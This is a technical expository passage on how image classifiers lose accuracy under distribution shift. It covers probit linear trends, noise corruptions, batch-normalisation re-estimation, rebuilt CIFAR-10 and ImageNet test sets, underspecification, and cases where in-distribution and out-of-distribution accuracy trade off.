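Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the accuracy of models trained on clean images, both on the clean test set and on two noisy versions of it. One version added isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent and equally strong at every pixel. The other added noise of similar overall magnitude, drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of CIFAR-10 images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so this noise forms soft blotches, whereas the isotropic noise looks like grain.

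On probit axes, a straight line fitted the isotropic results with an R² of 0.44 and the matched results with an R² of 0.93. Two models with the same clean accuracy could thus differ widely in accuracy on grainy images, but much less on blotchy ones. This is good evidence for the covariance argument, because the experiment came from the theory and the result could easily have contradicted it. The result is also a little surprising, because the argument concerns linear classifiers and Gaussian classes, while most of the models were nonlinear and classified non-Gaussian data.

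An R² of 0.93 is still short of the exact line in the theory. Part of the gap could come from how the noise was matched. The covariance of a whole dataset includes the differences between class means as well as the spread within each class. In the two-cloud model, if the noise has k times the covariance of the whole dataset, a signal-to-noise ratio of r becomes

r / √(1 + k(1 + r²)).

With k = 1, ratios of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.58, 0.82 and 0.90. The new ratio depends only on the old one, so every linear classifier still lies on one curve, but the curve flattens for the best classifiers. Noise matched to the spread within classes would give a straight line.

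The difference between 0.44 and 0.93 may simply reflect how much each kind of noise lowers accuracy, since noise of equal magnitude need not lower it equally. If one kind lowers every model's accuracy only a little, the models stay close to their original order and their results almost automatically fall near a line. A stricter experiment would adjust the strength of each noise until the average drop in accuracy was the same.

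Some other corruptions give close linear fits without any matching. The R² was 0.990 for fog, over 790 models, and 0.940 for brightness, over 519. Fog adds smooth cloud patterns that differ between images, and natural images also vary most in smooth patterns, so fog may act roughly like matched noise. But fog also brightens the image and lowers its contrast, and the covariance argument covers neither effect. Brightness is closer to shifting all images in one fixed direction, towards white. Theorem 1 does not cover this either, since it assumes a random direction and that the two classes move in opposite directions. In the Gaussian model, a classifier whose weights cancel out uniform brightness would lose no accuracy, while another equally accurate classifier might lose a lot. Some scatter is therefore expected, and it is unclear why there is so little.

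It is harder to explain why corruptions gave more linear trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, as Miller and colleagues found. They report this for each corruption in their main text but only for many in their appendix, and some ImageNet-C corruptions still show wide scatter. ImageNet photographs also have unequal variance in different directions, so by the covariance argument, isotropic noise should disrupt the linear trend there too. The two benchmarks differ in the models tested, the image sizes and the number of classes, and any of these might matter. Miller and colleagues leave the question open. They also say that an ideal theory would explain why fog and newly collected test sets give clean trends while simple noise does not, which their own theory does not do.

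### Using noise to measure the distance to the boundary

Researchers can also use Gaussian noise to learn about the shape of a network's decision boundary. Ford and colleagues added noise to one image at a time, so each cloud consists of noisy copies of a single photograph instead of different photographs from a class.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. As before, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is then Φ(−d/σ), which can be solved for the distance:

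d = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate).

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1 causes errors on 1% of an image's noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Random noise of this length causes an error only 1% of the time, but a change about 24 times smaller always causes one if it is in the right direction. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector would have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

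Adversarial examples are images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to make errors. If the formula holds for real networks, ordinary high-dimensional geometry is enough to explain these examples, even though they seem to suggest that the network's boundary has a strange shape.

To check this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a network trained on adversarial examples. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The search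 gives only an upper limit on the true distance, because a better attack might find a closer error.

The formula can fit single images less well. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the copies with noise of level 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula puts that boundary at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which the attack found a poodle error. But an attack that could target any wrong label found "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. With a thousand classes, an image has many boundaries around it, so agreement on one of them is weak evidence about the nearest.

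The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a version of this result for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier has a given error rate below 50% on noisy copies of an image, the median distance from those copies to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(error rate). A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape gives a shorter distance. Ford and colleagues found that the networks they tested were already close to the limit, so the median distance can increase much only if the error rate on noisy images falls.

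This suggests training on noise, and that does help with noise. It also has a cost that a single noise experiment would miss:

| Inception v3 trained on | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40.3% | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Noisy images | 67.5% | 54.0% | 39.0% |

Adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85% to 55%. A possible reason, based on the covariance argument, is that training on isotropic noise makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on smooth patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

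Training on the same noise used in testing does not eliminate the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise up to a standard deviation of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but 77.5% on new images with the same noise, while the ordinary network gets 95% of clean images right. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since noise destroys information. But given the gap between training and test accuracy, overfitting could also account for much of it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

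### Re-estimating the means and variances of features

If a corruption mostly shifts and rescales a network's features, it should be possible to undo part of the damage without labels. Batch normalisation, which many networks use, makes this easy. For each channel (a feature that a layer computes at every position in the image), it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the mean and standard deviation are computed from the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network normally uses fixed values from the training data.

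Fixed normalisation values can cause a network to lose information when the images change. Suppose a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on the training images, so normalisation gives it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On foggy images, the mean drops to 7 and the standard deviation to 1. Normalising with the training values then gives mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so 99.9% of the channel's values are negative. Many networks replace negative values with zero at the next step, which would leave this channel with almost no information. Normalising with values measured on foggy images restores mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

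In the Gaussian model, this corrects a shift and a change of scale that all classes share. It cannot correct for classes moving closer together relative to their spread. It also treats each channel separately, so it does not correct changes in how channels vary together.

Two groups tried this on corrupted images in 2020. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated the values for each corruption and severity. The accuracies on ImageNet-C were:

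| Network | Training values | Re-estimated on 8 images | Re-estimated on thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 65.2% | 68.2% | 70.3% |

AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images at random to make networks more robust. All 25 standard networks in a further test also improved, and their mean corruption error (mCE) often fell by about 10 points.

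In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly and loses 36.9 percentage points on corrupted ones. Re-estimating the feature means and variances recovers 11.5 of those points, or just under a third. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that changes in feature means and variances can mostly explain the loss. The remaining loss may be partly unavoidable and partly due to changes that rescaling each channel cannot correct.

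Better support comes from a distance they measured between the old and new values. For one channel with a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance is

(μₜ − μₛ)² + (σₜ − σₛ)²,

where s stands for the training data and t for the corrupted data. Averaged over the network, this distance tracked the error rate closely within families such as noise or blur. It still tracked the remaining error after re-estimation, so the size of the shift in means and variances was informative even about damage that correcting them did not repair.

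#### How many images it takes

With only a few images, the new estimates are noisy. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix them with the training values, as if the training data had contributed N extra images to a batch of n:

mean = (N·μₛ + n·μₜ)/(N + n),

and likewise for the variance. With N = 16, even a single corrupted image lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 71.4%. One image can be enough because a channel has a value at every position in it. Without any help from the training values (N = 0), it took about eight images to beat the unadapted network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

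The best N follows from a short calculation if one looks only at the mean and treats the n values as independent. A large N leaves an error of Nδ/(N + n), where δ is the true shift of the mean, and a small N leaves more sampling noise. The expected squared error is

(N²δ² + nσₜ²)/(N + n)²,

which is smallest at N = σₜ²/δ², whatever the batch size. For a shift of half a standard deviation that means N = 4, and for a quarter of a standard deviation N = 16. Schneider and colleagues recommend values from 8 to 128 for small batches, which in this simplified picture would suit shifts of roughly a third to a tenth of a standard deviation per channel.

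Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recalculated the batch-normalization means and variances for every batch and ignored the training values. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.3%, close to Schneider and colleagues' 62.2%. Batches of about 100 images gave nearly all the benefit. Reusing the values from a corruption's first batch for all later batches worked almost as well, so the gain depends on the general shift rather than on the particular images being classified.

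The effect of re-estimation also depends on which layers are corrected. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating only the last normalisation layer made performance worse than no re-estimation, because the earlier layers had already passed on badly scaled features and the last layer could not compensate. When Nado and colleagues trained a network with a single normalisation layer, just before the output, re-estimating that layer kept most of the benefit in calibration. Re-estimating every normalisation layer in a standard network reduced the mismatch in the covariance of the features but did not remove it, as expected from a method that can only shift and scale each channel separately.

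#### Where re-estimation fails

Re-estimation did not help on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating from large batches gave the same accuracy as using the training values, so sampling noise from small batches probably caused much of that fall. The accuracy lost on ImageNet-V2 therefore does not seem to come from a systematic change in feature means and variances. The same is true of ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, where the error rate stayed above 99%.

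Re-estimation also needs the whole batch to share one shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, re-estimation reduced ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. If half a batch is too bright and half too dark, the average brightness is about right, and subtracting it centres neither half. Nado and colleagues still found that re-estimation improved calibration on mixed corruptions. An unusual mix of classes in a batch would cause a different problem, the one that made recentring harmful for rare tumours.

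Large-scale pretraining removes most of the benefit. Re-estimation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE only went from 51.7% to 51.6%, and that of a larger version rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation hurt the performance of a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large dataset already contains many images that resemble the corrupted ones, so the stored values would need no correction.

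Batch normalisation does not cause the weakness. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it, and these had an mCE of about 72%, which is better than the ordinary network but much worse than the one with re-estimated statistics. Features probably shift in these networks too, but there are no stored means and variances to replace easily.

### Newer networks

Much of this evidence comes from older networks that vision transformers have replaced in many uses. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance from each input separately. This leaves no stored training mean or variance to update, so researchers adapt other parts of the network during testing. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) argues that normalisation cannot be enough, because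 corruptions change more than means and variances. The need for a batch is another weakness, and the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) studies adaptation to one image at a time, and its tests include a vision transformer on ImageNet-C.

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured how corruption changes the output features of CLIP on CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. It tracked the variance between class means and the variance of images around those means. Both shrank as the corruption became more severe, even for noise, which increases the variance of the pixels. Over 76 settings, the variance between class means had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

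Variance inflation in the image is thus no guide to what happens inside this network. Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a two-class model. CLIP scales every feature vector to length 1, and a corruption adds a component that all images share, which leaves less of that length for everything else. Let m be the squared length of the class signal, b the amount of irrelevant variation, and c and e the amounts of shared shift and random noise at full severity. Then

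variance between classes = m/(m + b + c + e), and variance within classes = (b + e)/(m + b + c + e).

With m = 20, b = 80, c = 80 and e = 20, the corruption halves the first variance from 0.20 to 0.10 and lowers the second from 0.80 to 0.50. Their ratio falls much less, from 0.25 to 0.20, because the shared shift c cancels. Accuracy in the Gaussian model depends on a ratio of this kind, so the shrinkage alone overstates how much harder the classes are to separate. The shared shift can still reduce accuracy because CLIP compares each image with fixed descriptions of the classes. A common component can favour one description over another, much as a shared translation favours one side of a fixed threshold. Bao and colleagues' method adjusts layer normalisation weights to increase the variance between predicted classes, and it improved accuracy even with very small batches.

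The largest recent models lose little accuracy on corrupted images. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model with seven billion parameters that learned without labels. A classifier trained on its features gets 88.4% of clean ImageNet images right and scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, apparently as an mCE. That would correspond to roughly 84% accuracy on corrupted images, a loss of about 0.2 probit units, compared with one unit for ResNet-50. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also lists fine-tuning large pretrained models among the methods that substantially improve robustness.

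*Later Is Better* (2026) shows that small transformers are still fragile. It tests two of them, DeiT-S and ViT-S, on a newer set of corruptions at the highest severity, while reducing the number of image patches they process. The accuracy of DeiT-S ranges from 19% on "inverse sparkles" to 66% on "brownish" noise, which is concentrated in smooth patterns. On blue noise, which is concentrated in fine detail, its accuracy is 50%. ViT-S is also more accurate on brownish noise (60%) than on blue noise (53%). This agrees with the covariance argument, since brownish noise is more like the natural variation of photographs, but it is only weak evidence because the benchmark is not designed to give the two kinds of noise equal strength.

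The link between accuracy and robustness looks weaker for models that combine images with language. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions and seven tasks on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. These models differ from one another in training data, image encoder and language model, whereas most of the networks behind the clean CIFAR-10 trends were trained on the same 50,000 images.

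## Comparisons of many models on new test sets

Nobody knows α, β or γ for newly collected photographs, but researchers can test many models on the old and new images and look for a pattern in each model's two accuracies.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built their new test sets mainly to check whether the old ones were still trustworthy. Researchers had compared models on the same images for almost ten years and kept whatever scored best, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. If so, gains on the old images should shrink on new ones.

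For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the original dataset was drawn, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. For ImageNet, they downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, starting with the year after the original collection ended. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a named class. Every grid included at least six images from the original test set, to measure how often the workers selected old images. Recht and colleagues then chose ten new images per class so that the selection rates roughly matched those for the old images, and checked every image by hand.

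Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Widely used networks typically lost about 8 and 11 points. The best straight lines through the results, in percent, were:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, whereas overfitting to the old test images would produce slopes below 1. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out overfitting that reduces every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point.

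The choice of images had a surprisingly large effect. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, using different selection rules:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a selection rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
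| Take the ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have the same source and hand-checked labels, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similarly weak ones.

The first row is puzzling because workers selected the old images 71% of the time, so the new ones should have been about as easy. Measurement noise could explain part of this. With about ten workers per image, an ambiguous photograph sometimes gets eight votes by chance. The Flickr candidates included many unsuitable images, while the old test set had already been cleaned once. A new image with eight votes is therefore more likely than an old one to have got them by chance, so matching the measured selection rates would leave the new set harder.

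The shift was also very hard to detect. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time. If no discriminator could do better, the total variation distance between the two sets of images would be about 6%, and no classifier could lose more than about 6 points. Most lost more, so the discriminator probably missed part of the difference. (It had only 3,200 training images, and its own score was uncertain by 3.5 points either way.)

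People did about as well on the new images that the networks found hardest as they did on the old images. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore looks avoidable, in the sense used earlier, although nobody knows which rule would avoid it.

### The same results on probit axes

Two models are enough to draw an illustrative line for ImageNet. The best network in the comparison fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In probits, the first went from 0.95 to 0.59 and the second from 0.16 to −0.15. The line through these two points is

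new probit = 0.94 × old probit − 0.30.

A third model, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new ones. The probit line predicts 25.3% on the new images. A straight line through the same two models on ordinary axes predicts 21.1%, and the line published by Recht and colleagues, which they fitted only to convolutional networks, predicts 18.8%. They also found that probit axes fit the results better across all their ImageNet models.

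In the difficulty model, a slope of 0.94 means that difficulty varies slightly more among the new images, and the negative intercept means that the new images are harder on average. If the old difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the new ones have a standard deviation of 1.12 and a mean 0.46 units higher. These values illustrate the model and are not measurements of the photographs, since any other standard deviation assumed for the old difficulties would fit the same line.

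The same calculation for CIFAR-10, using the most and least accurate models, gives a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of −0.54. For a 110-layer network with 93.5% accuracy on the old images, this line predicts 85.0% on the new ones, and the network scored 85.2%. The published slope of 1.69 is steep mostly because of the scale used. Every model loses roughly half a probit unit, which is 3 percentage points for a model at 98.4% and 15 for one at 83.3%.

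Theorem 1 cannot produce either line, because it allows no intercept. A line through zero that matches the best ImageNet network has a slope of 0.62. It predicts 54.0% for AlexNet, ten points too high, and predicts that the Fisher vector model would improve from 35.1% to 40.6%. This failure is unsurprising with a thousand classes, but it means that the rebuilt test sets support the theorem's prediction of a straight line, but not its formula for the line's position.

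### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest neighbours and random forests to recent deep networks. They ran about 100,000 evaluations, including those of partly trained versions.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
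| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
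| Wildlife cameras, trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

(The household-object task is to estimate an object's position and orientation, and the wildlife scores are an average over species instead of plain accuracy.)

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ID training data moved it along the line but not off it. For CIFAR-10.2, the R² stayed at 0.99 under each of these changes. Even models that work very differently lie on the same line, such as deep networks and a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels.

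Even when R² is close to 1, the line may not rank similar models correctly, because R² depends on how widely the ID accuracies vary. If models scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 probit units, R² is 0.99 when their ID probits have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 when that standard deviation is 0.1. In Recht and colleagues' results, the top four networks on the old ImageNet images were within half a percentage point of each other, and their order changed on the new images, where the first network came third and the fourth came first.

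Miller and colleagues also point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses is an easy way to get above the line. For a CIFAR-10 network with 95.9% accuracy on the old images and 89.7% on the new ones, replacing half of the answers with random guesses among the ten classes lowers the accuracies to 53.0% and 49.9%. Extending the CIFAR-10 line above to this range predicts about 32% on the new images, so the altered network is about 18 points above the trend. Researchers call this height above the trend effective robustness, and it is of little use unless the OOD accuracy is also high.

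### What pretraining changes

Many developers start with a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Miller and colleagues expected this to change the trend, because the network had already been trained on images from outside the ID distribution.

On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, fine-tuned networks had higher accuracy on both test sets but stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet helps with a wildlife camera at a new angle because it shows objects from many viewpoints, but that this variety doesn't help with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. This explanation fits the Gaussian account, in which extra data lift a model above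 the line only if they contain information about the shift.

They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, by matching ImageNet's classes to the ten in CIFAR-10. Nothing in these networks' training should favour either the old or the new CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracies fell on a separate line, closer to the line of equal accuracy on the two test sets but still below it. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

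CLIP was above the trend on all the natural ImageNet shifts that Miller and colleagues tested, and slightly above it on CIFAR-10.2. On satellite images, with only its last layer retrained, it was close to the trend. The researchers think this is because the captioned web images used to train CLIP include many cats and trucks but few satellite views.

More unlabelled data did not reliably help either. One CIFAR-10 network trained on extra images from Tiny Images lay exactly on the old line. A model trained on the same CIFAR-10 images had first filtered the extra images, which may have removed the variety that would have made them useful.

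These comparisons are from 2021 and are harder to make with models trained on much of the web. Such a model may have seen images like those in both test sets, so calling one of the sets ID is partly a convention.

### Where the line breaks down

The clearest failure is Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. Among networks with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues tried several changes:

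| Training and evaluation | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best ID accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs of each model barely changed the first result, so randomness in training cannot explain all the scatter. Some model designs must do consistently better than others at the new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet weakened the relationship further.

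Colour augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals, helped most. It raised average OOD accuracy and tightened the trend, and averaging removed most of the remaining scatter. But all the augmented networks had high ID accuracy, so Miller and colleagues caution that less accurate networks might not follow the same line.

The new hospital's stain would produce much the same results if it shifted both classes equally in the same direction. A linear classifier with 95% accuracy on two balanced classes would stay at 95% if it ignored colour. If it used colour enough that the data moved one standard deviation perpendicular to its boundary, its accuracy would drop to 86.8%, and at four standard deviations it would drop to 50.5%. Differences in how much the networks rely on colour could therefore explain the whole observed range.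 Colour augmentation would narrow that range by training every network to ignore the stain. This explanation is only a guess about deep networks, which may also fail in less regular ways.

The test set might be another cause. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, all from one hospital, and patches from the same slide look alike. If one slide's stain confuses a network, the network can misclassify thousands of patches together, so the measured accuracy is much noisier than it would be with 85,054 independent patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this problem by building CIFAR-10 test sets from altered copies of a few images. The trend was poor with one or two distinct images per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct images grew into the hundreds. Repeating images in the training set weakened the trend much less, with an R² of 0.89 even for two distinct training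 images per class.

An earlier version of the wildlife benchmark had a similar problem in its ID test set. Its creators had split photographs at random between training and testing, but the cameras shoot in bursts, so near-copies of some training images ended up in the test set. With this split, the fine-tuned networks formed an almost vertical line because they all had high ID accuracy but their OOD accuracies varied widely. The trend became much clearer after the creators split the photographs by date instead. The OOD photographs still came from cameras absent from the training data, so a weak trend can reflect a poor measurement of ID accuracy.

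### Equal ID accuracy and unequal OOD accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that such variation should be expected. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same ID accuracy. Developers usually treat these models as interchangeable, although the models may rely on different features and behave differently on new data.

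An earlier Gaussian example showed this on a small scale. Two classifiers that relied on different coordinates had the same ID accuracy, but the same noise reduced their accuracy by very different amounts. A developer could not have determined from any ID test which one to choose.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which a misleading feature improves ID accuracy. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. Any classifier trained for the highest ID accuracy would use those marks and would lose accuracy when they were absent. To tell the two apart, one can train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the failure is structural, every copy should fail in roughly the same way.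 If the copies fail differently, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues report evidence of underspecification in every application they tested, including medical images, language and health records.

D'Amour and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict the clean linear trends, and Miller and colleagues replied to it. They accept that accuracy varies widely on some corrupted images, but note that other corruptions give clean trends. D'Amour and colleagues also cited ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and places. Miller and colleagues answer that accuracy on ObjectNet varies somewhat more than on ImageNet but is still largely predictable from ImageNet accuracy.

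They find the medical evidence mixed. The eye images show underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues ran four significance tests on the skin images, with p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value of 0.03 or below would occur about 11% of the time.

The two positions are compatible, because under underspecification models with equal ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy, and under the linear trend they do not differ much on some shifts. It remains unclear how common each case is. The broadest evidence comes from Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and compared their accuracies on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*.

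OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line on only some of the pairs. On others, the networks had nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. On a third group, every network had low OOD accuracy, regardless of its ID accuracy. The remaining plots showed no clear pattern.

The vertical pattern might only mean that the ID test was so easy that good and bad networks scored about the same. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this explanation because the same designs should then have done best on every new dataset, but the order looked largely random. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a design could suit one kind of shift and not another.

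Of the possible predictors of OOD accuracy they compared, ID accuracy was the best one available from a single dataset. Accuracy on a different OOD dataset for the same task was better still. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images, such as foggy or noisy ones, added little to ID accuracy, which limits what corruption experiments can show about natural shifts.

### When higher ID accuracy costs OOD accuracy

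Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose across networks, and they concluded that raising ID accuracy was still a good strategy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues did find such falling trends. They argue that earlier comparisons missed them because of how their models were chosen.

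They started from ten networks that the benchmark's creators had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They kept each network's inner layers fixed and retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, for one to ten passes through the data. They used ten new seeds for each network and training length, producing 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every original network, the classifiers trained longer had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were so small that some trends were visible only in enlarged plots.

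To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in groups of 24 with a penalty for being alike. The penalty sums, over all pairs in a group, the dot product between the directions in which their outputs change fastest. A linear classifier's output changes fastest along its weight vector, so the penalty pushes the weight vectors apart and makes each classifier rely on different features. The falling trend was now obvious in some of the plots, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

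The two-cloud model can reproduce this with one reliable coordinate and one misleading one. Let the object in a photograph have class means of ±1.5 and the background have class means of ±1, each with standard deviation 1. The classifier gives the object a weight of 1.5 and the background a weight that varies. In the new data, the background means shrink to ±0.5, shrink to zero, or swap sides:

| Weight on the background | ID accuracy | Background half as informative | Background uninformative | Background reversed |
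|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 94.3% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 93.6% | 89.4% | 75.6% |

A weight of 1 gives the best ID accuracy. Under the mildest shift, OOD accuracy rises and then falls, as in some of Teney and colleagues' plots. Under the largest shift, OOD accuracy falls by almost 18 points as ID accuracy rises by three. Theorem 1 excludes this trade-off because it assumes a shift in a random direction. Here, the shift changes a coordinate that helps classifiers on ID data. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a misleading feature can lower the ID error and raise the OOD error.

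They also showed that the pattern is easy to miss. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten original networks together, the falling trends vanished and the points formed a vertical line like the ones Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The original networks differed so much in accuracy at the new hospital that the smaller trend within each one was hidden. Camelyon17 therefore seems to combine D'Amour and colleagues' two problems: changing the seed changes the OOD accuracy, and training longer for ID accuracy then reduces it.

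The trend also appeared without the unusual training penalty, which few developers would use. Teney and colleagues found falling trends of varying strength on four of five further datasets using standard training methods. The clearest were on a dataset of research papers that changes over time, and on Waterbirds, where the photographs' backgrounds are a misleading clue to the kind of bird. On both, the stage of training with the highest ID accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy.

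Published work on language models includes similar cases. On three benchmarks for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the training data contain known shortcuts, methods that did better on ID data did worse on OOD data. In question-answering experiments by the same researchers, where the shift was milder, ID and OOD accuracy rose together.

None of this shows how common falling trends are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The usual way of choosing models makes it harder. If researchers keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy, they discard any that are less accurate on ID data but more accurate on other data, so their results cannot show whether the trade-off exists. A developer who expects a shift can avoid this by saving models from several stages of training and comparing them on labelled data from more than one source.

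## Whether network features behave like Gaussian data

The argument for Gaussian models of deep networks applies to the networks' features, not to inputs such as photographs or sentences, which nobody believes are Gaussian. It doesn't need every feature to be Gaussian, because a much weaker assumption is enough.

### Why a few directions can be enough

Most classification networks end in a linear layer. The network turns an input into a feature vector h, gives each class k a score wₖᵀh + bₖ, and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of

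(w₁ − w₂)ᵀh + b₁ − b₂,

which is a linear classifier with a threshold. Its accuracy depends on how this one weighted sum varies within each class. If it follows a bell curve in both classes, the accuracy formula applies, however strangely the features behave in other directions. A network with a thousand classes needs more, because the correct class has to beat 999 others and the 999 differences in score would have to be Gaussian together.

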